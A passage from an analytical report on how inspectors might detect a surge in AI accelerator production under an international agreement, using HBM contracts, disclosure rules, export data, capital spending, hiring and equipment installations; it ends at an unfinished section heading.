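SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes both Samsung and SK Hynix as sold out until 2029, but for SK Hynix, at least, that includes purchases still under discussion. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) reports that the company wants to keep its uncommitted capacity flexible. A government that controlled SK Hynix could therefore redirect close to half of its output without breaking a long-term agreement.

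SK Hynix also says customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Some of that demand is probably inflated, for the same reason that chipmakers request too many lithography machines during a shortage. A signed contract with a deposit is better evidence than a request, because the buyer could lose money if it doesn't need the memory.

The contracts do not show how much HBM each customer will get. SK Hynix has not published its customers' volumes, and its long-term agreements also cover ordinary memory. Outsiders are not even sure which company sells the most HBM. 권 and 박 cite an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung had probably overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter. If outsiders cannot tell which company is ahead, they are unlikely to be able to use public accounts to spot a small diversion of HBM.

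New memory fabs could also make timing harder to estimate. Like Intel, SK Hynix plans to build the shells of its next fabs early. It will then open the clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires, so a finished shell might start producing memory in a year or stand half empty for three.

### From memory to accelerators

HBM sets an upper limit on how many accelerators a state can make, because none of them works without it. The limit is

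N = G × y / g

where:

- G is the amount of HBM the state has, in gigabytes
- y is the share that ends up in working accelerators
- g is the amount of HBM in each accelerator

Suppose inspectors learn that a state has received 3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory of 36 gigabytes each, or 108 million gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra uses eight such stacks, or 288 gigabytes. If 5% of the memory is lost in packaging and testing, the state can make at most 108 million × 0.95 / 288, or about 356,000, such accelerators.

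A company could make more accelerators if it used less memory in each. According to 권 and 박, some of SK Hynix's customers are considering stacks of eight layers instead of 12 because memory is so scarce. The table shows how many accelerators of each design the same quantity of memory could supply, if the memory maker produced the right stacks for that design.

| Design | HBM per accelerator | Maximum number | In H100-equivalents |
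|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 356,000 | 890,000 |
| Blackwell with eight-layer stacks | 192 GB | 534,000 | 1.3 million |
| H200 | 144 GB | 712,000 | 712,000 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |

The last column counts each Blackwell as about 2.5 H100s. The number of accelerators varies by a factor of 3.6, but their total computing power varies by less than a factor of two. Inspectors who do not know what a state is designing should therefore express the limit as computing power, and use the highest figure to be safe.

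The calculation also works in reverse. A state that wanted 300,000 Blackwell Ultras would need about 91 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 2.5 million stacks. Each stack weighs roughly 0.2 grams, so the full order would weigh about half a tonne without packaging and fit in one van. Guards at a factory gate would struggle to stop such a shipment, so inspectors would want production records and serial numbers from the memory makers.

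Only three companies make HBM in large quantities, though Chinese firms are trying to join them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration, together with TSMC's dominance of packaging, makes it feasible to monitor the production of every new accelerator. That seems technically right, but the paper deliberately leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and memory makers would be reluctant to show foreign inspectors their yields and customer lists.

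### Contracts that companies must disclose

South Korea's main stock exchange requires a listed company to disclose a sales contract promptly if it is worth at least 5% of the company's sales in the previous year, or 2.5% for large companies. In October 2026 Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced such a contract, to supply 360.5 billion won ($271 million) of memory-chip substrates throughout 2027, according to Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics signs KRW 360.5bn memory substrate supply deal* (2026). Tsai (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics extends long-term contracts to memory substrates, totaling KRW4.3T*, points out that the company did not name the customer or say what the memory was for. Observers learned the size and timing of the order within days, but could not tell whether it was related to accelerators.

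The disclosure threshold depends on a company's sales, so the smallest companies reveal the most. Hanmi Semiconductor disclosed in June 2024 that SK Hynix had ordered 150 billion won of HBM bonding machines, nearly as much as Hanmi's entire sales in 2023. At the time, Hanmi would have had to disclose any order above 8 billion won, or about $6 million.

SK Hynix is at the other extreme, with sales that reached 236.5 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026 and could pass 340 trillion for the year. In that case, the rule would apply to a contract signed in 2027 only if it exceeded about 8.5 trillion won ($6.4 billion). At a guessed price of $1,000 per stack, a customer could buy enough memory for 800,000 Blackwell-class accelerators and stay just below the threshold.

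In Taiwan, equipment orders can be tracked through the buyers, because public companies must announce large purchases within two days and normally name the seller. The threshold is NT$1 billion (about $30 million) for large companies and half that for smaller ones. TSMC's August 2024 purchase of a display factory from Innolux, which TSMC wanted for packaging, became public under similar rules. Nvidia's new packaging agreement with SPIL, which Nam mentions, should lead to announcements of machine purchases for SPIL. If none appear, the expansion is probably further off than Nvidia implied.

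Japanese companies also have to announce major investments soon after their boards approve them. Ibiden published its plan for Ono on the evening of 30 November, and its shares rose by as much as 10% the next day. An analyst at Nomura said the investment was larger than expected, so even well-informed people learned something from the announcement.

A state could avoid most of these disclosures by splitting an order into several contracts, buying through an unlisted company, or asking the stock exchange to let a supplier keep the details confidential. These methods work best when the supplier's own government helps. A foreign buyer acting alone would have to persuade each supplier to risk a fine, and some would refuse.

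### How fast sales and export figures could show a jump

Listed companies in Taiwan must publish each month's sales by the 10th of the next month. A substrate shipped in March would therefore appear in the figures by 10 April, a delay of 10 to 40 days depending on the shipping date. For most quarterly accounts, the delay is one to four months.

South Korea publishes export data faster. Its customs service releases figures for the first ten days of the month on about the 11th and for the first 20 days on about the 21st, and the trade ministry releases figures for the whole month on the 1st of the next. These early figures give semiconductors as a single category, by value. Statistics with product codes, destinations and weights follow around the middle of the next month. Much of Korea's HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging, so a rise in memory exports to Taiwan is more informative than a rise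 in the total.

The figures would come out quickly, but a surge might be too small to see in them. Making 50,000 Blackwell Ultras a month takes about 420,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. At $1,000 a stack, that is $420 million a month, or 1.6% of SK Hynix's monthly sales alone in the third quarter of 2026. The company's sales had just risen by 32% in three months, so another 1.6% would not stand out.

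A surge would be easier to see in the sales of small suppliers. If each of the 50,000 substrates cost $150, again a guess, they would add $7.5 million a month to the maker's sales, or 5% for a company that sells $150 million a month. Monthly sales often vary by this much for ordinary reasons, so an analyst would want the increase to last at least three months. A maker of bonding machines might see its sales double.

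If a state orders its stacks on day one and L is eight months, the stacks leave the memory factory in month 6. Korean figures could include them within ten days, but collecting three months of figures would take until month 9. If governments then needed three more months to agree on what the figures meant, D would be 12 months. With Q/r at six months, the warning time would be 8 + 6 − 12 = 2 months. If the memory maker had instead reported the order to inspectors in month 2, the same governments would have had nine months of warning.

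Public holidays can badly distort the ten-day export figures. When Korea's autumn holiday falls in early October, the first ten days of the month may have only four or five working days, so exports appear to fall sharply. Analysts correct for this by comparing exports per working day. Micron also stacks HBM in Taiwan, where TSMC can package it, so that memory may not appear in Korean data.

A government could stop publishing its trade figures, but its trading partners may still publish theirs. Taiwan, for example, publishes its imports from Korea, which an observer could compare with Korea's export figures. A country that suddenly stopped publishing statistics it had released for decades would also attract attention.

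### When the figures mislead

Some large orders are for accelerators that everyone has agreed to allow. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia to sell H200s to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million. A million H200s need 144 million gigabytes of HBM, over 1.5 times as much as the 300,000 Blackwell Ultras in the example above. An observer who saw the memory orders but did not know about the licences could have mistaken the orders for a sign of a surge. The orders might also not have led to any accelerators for China. According to CNAS, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips in March because the Chinese sales had stalled.

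Under a treaty, inspectors could subtract the memory in declared accelerators from the memory factories had shipped. The rest would be in stock, scrapped or missing. This works well only if the records are accurate. If the world lawfully made 5 million accelerators a year and inspectors could not account for 3% of the memory, that memory would be enough for 150,000 more.

Price rises can easily be mistaken for extra production. SK Hynix's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80% (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). No memory maker can quadruple its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. CNAS says that some memory prices rose by over 600% in 2025. The 32% rise in sales over the previous quarter could also have combined a 20% rise in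 price with a 10% rise in volume. Customs data can help separate the two because they include weights, which don't change with price. The weights are less helpful when exporters switch from ordinary memory to HBM, which is worth much more per gram.

Late deliveries produce another false jump. 박 and 권 report that SK Hynix's second-quarter results disappointed investors because shipments of some of its more valuable products had slipped to the second half of the year. Part of the next quarter's increase therefore probably came from memory that customers had expected earlier. Averaging over two quarters would remove most of this effect but delay the signal by another three months.

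Buying ahead of new controls is the hardest case to distinguish from a surge, because the buyer does want more memory than it currently needs. Chinese firms stocked up on HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Buyers could also stockpile substrate film after Ajinomoto reportedly told Chinese customers that it would cut supplies by 30%, and almost every component while governments were negotiating a cap. Such purchases usually rise before the deadline and fall sharply after it, whereas a surge needs a steady supply for as long as production lasts. An observer could therefore tell them apart by waiting two or three months past the deadline. Asking the buyer where the parts are would be quicker, and inspectors should count them in any case, since a stockpile of HBM would shorten a later surge.

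## Capital spending announcements and hiring

A state that is ordering HBM and substrates may be less than a year from its first accelerators. Capital spending on buildings and machines can give an earlier sign. A listed chipmaker usually tells investors about a new fab two to four years before production starts, but companies often postpone or drop these plans. Hiring comes later and is better evidence that a fab will open.

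### Plans, commitments and payments

Press reports tend to use "investment" for plans, signed contracts and payments alike. Dropping a plan costs a company almost nothing, unlike breaking a contract.

| Stage | Where a listed company reports it | Where a government reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Guidance to investors, board announcements | Budget proposals, the announced size of a subsidy fund |
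| Commitment | Purchase obligations in the notes to its accounts | Signed grant agreements |
| Payment | Cash-flow statement | Records of grants paid |

Guidance is a company's own forecast, usually for the current year. In July 2026, TSMC raised its capital spending guidance for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Anyone can check the guidance in January, but the Arizona figure has no end date. When an analyst asked about the schedule, chief executive C.C. Wei said it would "depend on the market situation".

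Accounting rules in Taiwan and South Korea require companies to disclose how much they have contracted to spend on property and equipment, but they usually give a single total without naming suppliers or sites. Nvidia's accounts are more useful. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it has to reserve supplies and capacity from other firms, and its obligations to them rose from $45.8 billion to $50.3 billion in the three months to October 2025. A jump in these obligations is more specific to accelerators than a jump in TSMC's spending, because TSMC also uses its machines to make phone chips.

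Payments show that a company is committed to its spending plans, but they come late and unevenly. TSMC paid $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, just after raising its budget, it paid $13.8 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company left its budget for the year unchanged. Someone looking only at payments might have concluded that TSMC was slowing down.

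A later rise in depreciation confirms that new capacity has arrived, because companies spread the cost of a machine over its working life, starting when the machine is ready for use.

Government money goes through similar stages. The United States provisionally offered Intel up to $8.5 billion in March 2024 and signed an agreement for $7.86 billion that November, but had paid only about $2.2 billion by August 2025. China's third national chip fund was set up in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Shareholders promise to pay in registered capital over several years, so the figure is weak evidence of what the fund has bought.

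### From spending to output

TSMC's capital spending rose from $17.2 billion in 2020 to $30 billion in 2021 and $36.3 billion in 2022. The rise began in the first quarter of 2021. TSMC started volume production on its 3-nanometre process seven quarters later, in the fourth quarter of 2022, and reported its first 3-nanometre revenue after ten quarters, in the third quarter of 2023. The rise in spending corresponds only loosely to 3-nanometre production, because part of the money went to older processes and TSMC had started preparing the 3-nanometre fab before 2021.

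Cuts in capital spending also affect supply after a lag. TSMC's spending fell to about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, and memory makers cut theirs too. CNAS blames this caution for much of the chip shortage in 2026, two to three years later.

In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that the company's 2026 capital budget would add almost nothing to supply in 2026, a little in 2027, and substantial amounts only in 2028 and 2029. Output also takes time to grow after volume production begins. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but brought in only 3% of wafer revenue two quarters later, and 8% the quarter after that.

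Individual projects are easier to trace than yearly totals:

| Project | Announced or approved | First output | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | October 2026 | First half of 2028 (planned) | 15–20 |
| SK Hynix M15X | April 2024 | February 2026 | 22 |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, first line | October 2014 | July 2017 | 33 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | November 2021 | December 2024 | 37 |
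| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 53–55 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 55–57 |

The first row matters most for warning time. TSMC can probably promise a fab so soon only because it already has a site with water, power and experienced staff nearby. A government with power over a company that has these advantages would need less than Wei's two to three years to build a fab.

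SK Hynix's M15X, a memory fab in Cheongju, is a good example because the company kept to its schedule. It announced that its board had approved 5.3 trillion won for the building, and that equipment would bring the total above 20 trillion won in the long term. The company thought it could open the fab by the end of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025"*. The fab opened that October, when the first equipment began to arrive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025). HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges* gives February 2026 as the planned start for HBM wafers. By October 2026, SK Hynix expected the fab to reach maximum capacity by the end of the year, according to 杨's Chinese summary of its results, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (2026).

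With seven to nine months for HBM production and packaging, memory from M15X probably first reached finished accelerators between September and November 2026, about 30 months after the board's decision. Suppose a state had done the same for a surge, memory was the longest step, Q/r was six months, and governments needed six months to accept a sign. Governments that reacted to the board's announcement would have had 30 months of warning. They would have had nine months if they had waited for the accounts covering the quarter in which the first machines arrived, which SK Hynix published 21 months after the decision.

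The announcement was a less reliable guide to production capacity. SK Hynix first planned 32,000 wafers a month for M15X and then considered nearly doubling that, according to TrendForce.

The date a board approves spending is a better starting point for estimating when a fab will open than the date the project is announced. SK Hynix announced its plan for a 120-trillion-won cluster of fabs in Yongin in 2019. Its board approved 9.4 trillion won for the first fab only in July 2024 and added 21.6 trillion won in February 2026, to be spent by the end of 2030, according to Argus' *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026). The first clean room should open in February 2027, eight years after the announcement but 31 months after the board's first approval.

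A paused fab project can come back quickly. Samsung stopped work on its P5 fab at Pyeongtaek in early 2024, when memory was selling badly, and announced in November 2025 that it would resume, with production in 2028. It then brought forward the start of construction on a twin fab from early 2027 to July 2026, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post that relies on a Korean newspaper.

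### Why a surge could disappear in a large budget

Capacity does not rise in proportion to capital spending. TSMC says that 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more per unit than 3-nanometre capacity, so a budget that is 50% larger buys less than 50% more wafers. *SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정"* (권, 2026) reports a similar statement from SK Hynix about memory, that some of its spending goes into more complex products and supply does not rise in proportion.

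For a company like TSMC, a bigger problem is that a surge would be cheap. TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona on capacity for 20,000 wafers a month. By the earlier rough estimate, making 50,000 single-processor accelerators a month takes about 1,250 wafers, and that much capacity would cost $750 million at the Arizona price. Newer processes cost more, so the total is perhaps $1 billion. TSMC's spending guidance for 2026 is a range $4 billion wide, so the extra spending could fit within it.

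Analysts could not detect such a sum either. Before TSMC raised its budget in July, their average forecast for its spending was $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). The midpoint of the new range was $8.4 billion higher, enough for about eight surges of this size. Wallstreetcn reports that forecasts for 2027 include $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion.

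TSMC's capital spending guidance is fairly accurate over a few months. The company forecast $38–42 billion for 2025, narrowed the range to $40–42 billion in October (Webull, *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025), and spent $40.9 billion. The guidance was less accurate in 2022, when TSMC planned to spend $40–44 billion and spent $36.3 billion as demand for phones and PCs fell.

Capital spending is a useful sign mainly when a state has little chip industry and must pay $10–20 billion for a first fab. An established producer could raise output without much new spending. TSMC, for example, is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production and moving work between processes to raise output until new fabs open.

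### The cloud companies' budgets

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI, according to CNAS. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects cloud companies' spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027. These budgets cover accelerators, buildings and power equipment, so they indicate demand rather than production.

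Cloud companies' announcements can come before chipmakers' spending plans. Morningstar interprets TSMC's July increase in capital spending as a response to cloud companies raising their budgets for 2027. The delay varies, however. Spending on AI data centres took off after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its 2022 level until 2025.

Chipmakers were slow to expand partly because buyers had misled them during the shortage that followed the pandemic, ordering the same chips twice and leading manufacturers to build too much. Treaty inspectors could copy two checks that chipmakers now make. TSMC sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, and SK Hynix looks at whether its customers can raise the money.

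A surge would also be small compared with these budgets. At about $30,000 each, 300,000 accelerators would cost $9 billion, or 1.3% of the five companies' spending. A state could also buy the accelerators itself, leaving the cloud companies' budgets unchanged. Spending figures would be more useful under a cap, because inspectors would know roughly what the permitted accelerators and their data centres should cost. If a company spent several billion dollars more than that, inspectors could ask what it had bought.

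### Fabs that came late or never

In January 2022, Intel announced that it would build two fabs in Ohio for $20 billion and begin production in 2025. By the end of 2023, according to its yearly report to the state, it had spent about $1.5 billion there and signed contracts for about $3 billion more. Together these came to less than a quarter of the planned spending, with at most two years left, so an observer could have seen that Intel would miss the 2025 date. Intel now expects production to begin in 2030 or 2031.

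Intel announced a project in Magdeburg, Germany, in March 2022 at €17 billion. In June 2023 it raised the figure to €30 billion, with Germany promising almost €10 billion in subsidies. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025 without having built anything. The increase in planned spending was therefore not a sign of progress.

Samsung planned to start production at its fab in Taylor, Texas, in the second half of 2024. It put up most of the building but then delayed installing machines because it lacked customers. In July 2025 it disclosed a $16.5 billion contract that gave it a reason to open the fab. Samsung didn't name the customer, but Elon Musk soon identified it as Tesla.

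A company can also change which chips it plans to make at a fab. TSMC announced its second Kumamoto fab in 2024 for processes no finer than 6 nanometres, which are poorly suited to the newest accelerators. It now plans to make 3-nanometre chips there from 2028, so an analyst who had stopped tracking the fab in 2024 would have had to start again.

Announcements failed in these cases because Intel ran short of money and customers, and Samsung lacked customers. The cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often announcements fail. A state preparing a surge would be its own customer and might not care about profit. Analysts should therefore expect many false alarms from commercial announcements, but should not count on similar delays if the state is paying.

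### Listed companies and state-funded ones

A listed company that concealed a large fab would risk fines and lawsuits. Its investors also ask about spending every quarter, though they don't always get an answer. In July, an analyst asked TSMC's finance chief for a three-year figure, but the finance chief declined to give one and said only that spending would be much higher than in the past three years.

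A company with state owners may still disclose its finances. SMIC has large state shareholders but is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and it reported capital spending of about $7.5 billion in 2023 and $7.3 billion in 2024. But it does not break down its sales by process, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went into 7-nanometre production. The Chinese memory maker CXMT published years of accounts at the end of 2025 because it wanted to sell shares. A state that could fund its chipmakers entirely would not need to let them sell shares or publish accounts.

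Unlisted firms such as SwaySure and SiCarrier have to disclose very little to the public, so observers have to work from company registries, land sales, local budgets and public tenders for equipment. These records can be useful. A district government revealed HSMC's money troubles, for example. But they depend on local officials not being ordered to keep quiet. A national government could also pay for a surge from a secret part of its military budget. China's published defence budget for 2025 was about $250 billion, so $1 billion for a new production line would be 0.4% of it.

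A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring every chipmaker, publicly listed or not, to give inspectors its equipment contracts and payment records. The inspectors could then check these against the suppliers' reports.

### Whom a fab hires, and when

Building a fab and running it employ mostly different people. The table gives rough estimates for a new fab that processes about 20,000 wafers a month.

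| Workers | Number | When they start, in months before first output |
|---|---|---|
| Building trades, such as electricians, pipefitters and welders | 5,000–10,000 at the peak | 30 to 6 |
| Process engineers, who work out the settings for each manufacturing step | 300–500 | 24 to 12 |
| Equipment engineers, who get the machines working and keep them working | 300–500 | 18 to 9 |
| Technicians, who run and repair the machines day to day | 600–1,000 | 12 to 3 |

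Intel forecast that its two Ohio fabs would need 7,000 construction workers and 3,000 permanent staff. TSMC originally planned for 1,600 permanent jobs in Arizona.

Hiring in the building trades comes first but is weak evidence, since data centres and drug factories need the same pipefitters and electricians. Process engineers are much more specific to chips, and a company in a country with few of them has to start hiring early. TSMC, for example, began sending newly hired American engineers to Taiwan in 2021 for training that lasted a year or more, over three years before its Arizona fab started production.

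As with spending, an established producer would need few extra people. At TSMC Arizona's ratio of employees to wafers, a line for 1,250 wafers a month would employ about 100. TSMC has roughly 80,000 employees and loses 3–4% of them a year, so it already replaces about 3,000 people annually, and another 100 hires would be hard to notice from outside. A new entrant hiring its first 500 process engineers would be much easier to notice, because most of them would have to come from a handful of companies.

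### What job advertisements can predict

In a 2020 study, the accounting researchers Elizabeth Gutiérrez, Ben Lourie, Alexander Nekrasov and Terry Shevlin found that when US companies posted more jobs online, their later financial results tended to improve. This makes sense, because a company that expects more work needs more people. But a tendency across many firms can't be used to date the opening of a particular factory.

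Job advertisements also miss much hiring. Steven Davis, Jason Faberman and John Haltiwanger reported in 2013 that US workplaces with no open vacancies at the end of a month made 42% of the next month's hires. They also found that fast-growing employers fill their vacancies more quickly. A count of open positions would therefore understate hiring at a rapidly expanding fab.

Neither study looked at fabs, and there seems to be no published test of whether job advertisements predict chip production. In a simple test, researchers could collect archived advertisements from within commuting distance of fabs that opened between 2015 and 2025, and measure how many months before first output the postings for process and equipment engineers began to rise. They would also need to include cancelled projects like Magdeburg, or the test would overstate how well advertisements predict production.

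Until someone does this, the text of job advertisements is probably more informative than their number. One posting that asks for experience with HBM bonding, from a company that has never made HBM, would be a better reason to look closer than a hundred postings for "engineers". Some companies also leave advertisements up just to collect applications, with no intention of hiring soon.

Hiring was a clear false alarm at HSMC in Wuhan. HSMC and a similar venture in Jinan recruited more than 100 experienced engineers and managers from TSMC, according to an August 2020 Nikkei report. Neither venture ever made chips for sale, and the engineers, though well paid, had almost nothing to run.

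Governments can also remove this sign by restricting job advertisements. In April 2021 Taiwan told recruitment companies to take down advertisements for jobs in mainland China, to stop its engineers from leaving. That may have slowed the recruiters, but it also pushed them to contact engineers privately, which outsiders cannot count. A state with a secret project would prefer to recruit privately anyway, as China reportedly did for its EUV prototype.

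### Field engineers from the equipment makers

Makers of chipmaking machines send their own engineers to install them. The engineers arrive with the machines, which for EUV means about eight to 11 months before the first accelerators. Their arrival comes much later than a spending plan or the first hiring of process engineers, but it is much better evidence, because an equipment maker has little reason to send a team to a fab that is not getting ready to produce.

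HSMC had a lithography machine that it wasn't using. An inspector could have learned within days that production was not close by asking ASML whether a team was installing the machine.

Equipment makers often keep staff inside large fabs for years. When the United States restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, US toolmakers withdrew engineers from the memory maker YMTC within days. The toolmakers knew which fabs their engineers were in and what work they were doing. Outsiders usually see only hints, such as an equipment maker advertising for service engineers in a town where it has never had an office. Those advertisements can appear several months before the machines arrive, because new engineers need training.

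Inspectors could detect an EUV installation from reports of field engineers' assignments. Even if governments took three months to accept what the reports meant, they would have 11 to 14 months before a state had made 300,000 accelerators at a rate of 50,000 a month. The assignments would also show whether a fab was putting a machine to work or keeping it in a crate. The reports would not cover domestic toolmakers such as SiCarrier.

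## Could a surge begin without these signs?

Equipment orders, spending plans and field engineers can warn other states only if a surge produces them. The argument that a surge could not begin unnoticed has four premises:

1. A surge requires new machines or parts.
2. Only a few suppliers make them.
3. Outsiders can learn of the orders.
4. Outsiders will interpret the orders correctly.

The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. If each had an 85% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 52%. They are probably not independent, since a secretive state would make both the third and fourth less likely to be true.

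### Why a hidden supply chain looks infeasible

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab capable of making frontier accelerators is too big and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They worry that better algorithms may later let a state do dangerous things with fewer or simpler accelerators, which a smaller fab could make. Even then, they think a hidden data centre would be harder to find than a hidden fab.

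Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view from the supply side in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Fewer than 20 facilities make the processors for the most advanced accelerators, and Scher and Thiergart judge that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production "for years". ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), so a complete register would have only 340 entries.

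A state could try to build its own supply chain instead. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that this would probably take even an advanced country over a decade. The piece presents its proposals as first-draft ideas, but ASML's history supports the estimate. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019.

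Supporters can also point out that observers need to find only one sign of a surge to catch a cheat. If a surge required five large purchases, and each independently had an even chance of escaping notice, the chance of all five escaping would be only 1 in 32.

This is a good argument against secret factories, but a state with a large, well-known chip industry does not need a secret factory. It may not need to make five purchases either.

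### Surges from installed capacity

A state with idle or diverted production lines has to order very little. If it already has memory and substrates, its lead time is only the five months that production takes.

Rushing the wafers might save another month. Fabs often let urgent wafers jump the queue at each machine, and by rough estimate a rushed wafer can finish in two months instead of three. This works for a few per cent of a fab's wafers at most, because each rushed wafer delays the others. A surge could fit within that limit, since the 50,000 single-processor accelerators a month in the earlier examples need only about 1,250 wafers.

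Phone makers would barely notice the loss of 1,250 wafers a month. A wafer yields very roughly 500 phone processors, so they would lose the processors for about 600,000 phones a month, or 0.6% of the phones sold worldwide. A surge ten times as large would take the processors for 6 million phones a month, and phone makers would certainly complain.

Diversion needs some preparation. The fab must have an accelerator design that suits its process and the masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns) for that design. A new design takes a year or more. TSMC already has such designs and masks, since it makes accelerators and phone chips on some of the same processes.

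A restarted line is a little easier to spot than a diverted one. It needs gases, blank wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose. Photoresist keeps for only about six months to a year, so a fab idle for longer has to buy more. Most advanced photoresist comes from a few Japanese companies. A fab that switches from phone chips to accelerators can keep buying the same supplies.

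The fastest route is to divert accelerators already being made, which requires no increase in production. A country that lawfully makes 50,000 accelerators a month, each taking five months, always has about 250,000 in progress. If its government stopped sending finished accelerators to declared data centres, it would accumulate that many within five months, nearly as many as the 300,000 in the earlier examples, and no supplier would receive an unusual order.

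| What the state already has | Time to first accelerators | Purchases outsiders might still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Idle or diverted lines | 8 months | HBM and substrates |
| The same lines, with HBM and substrates in stock | 4–5 months | Photoresist and gases, if the lines were idle |
| Packaging line, finished processors and HBM | 4–6 months | Substrates |
| The same, with substrates in stock | 2 months | Almost none |
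| A line that lawfully makes accelerators | Days | None |

The third row shows that a state with all the processors and memory it needed would still wait up to half a year if it had not obtained the boards to mount them on, even though the boards are cheap.

### The parts that Chinese firms held

Component stocks can be very large. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million processors made by TSMC, mostly through another company, before TSMC stopped supplying them in late 2024. It also estimated that Chinese firms had bought about 13 million HBM stacks, mainly from Samsung, before the United States restricted HBM sales that December.

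The 2.9 million processors were enough for about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, which have one processor each, and 1.05 million of the newer 910C, which have two. At four HBM stacks per 910B and eight per 910C, these accelerators would use 11.6 million stacks, so the memory roughly matched the processors. A 910C has about four-fifths of the rated speed of an H100, and a 910B has a little over a third. Together, the parts were enough for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the 300,000 in the earlier examples.

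Huawei turned these parts into accelerators gradually, at a pace of about 67,000 a month in 2025. A state that started with the same parts and worked at that pace would make roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents a month. It would have 300,000 nine or ten months after its decision, and by then its last large orders for processors and memory might be two years old.

A stockpile of components supports only one burst of production, though one burst may be enough to train the forbidden model. SemiAnalysis expected memory to limit Huawei's production once the foreign HBM ran out. It thought the Chinese memory maker CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators.

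Outsiders noticed the memory sooner than the processors. In August 2024, four months before the restrictions, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. The processors became public knowledge only that October, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found one made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B. TSMC had known about every wafer but not about the real customer, so supplier reports can mislead when the customer they list is not the real one.

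### What inspectors could see inside a fab

Inspectors might still detect a surge that used installed capacity, because they don't depend on orders. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that governments could shut down accelerator production and still monitor the fabs that make other chips. This seems technically feasible, since an H100's processor is about eight times the area of a phone processor and an inspector could tell the two apart by looking at a finished wafer. For accelerators that combine several smaller processors, as AMD's do, the inspector would also need to check the design.

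If inspectors noticed a restart within two weeks, and governments took three months to accept their report, D would be 3.5 months. With Q/r at six months, the warning time for idle lines would be 5 + 6 − 3.5 = 7.5 months, compared with three months in the earlier table. For a state with a full set of parts and a packaging line, it would be 4.5 months. Inspectors could lengthen this warning time by keeping the parts under seal or limiting how many a factory may hold.

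The inspectors would have to cover the much larger number of fabs that make no declared accelerators. A government would also have to give foreigners access to its chipmakers' most valuable secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that countries already have such monitoring in place and do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Inspectors are also easy to expel. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and restarted its reactor within about two months. The sign was unmistakable, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. On-site inspection can make D very short, but this helps only if a government is willing to use the time.

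### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

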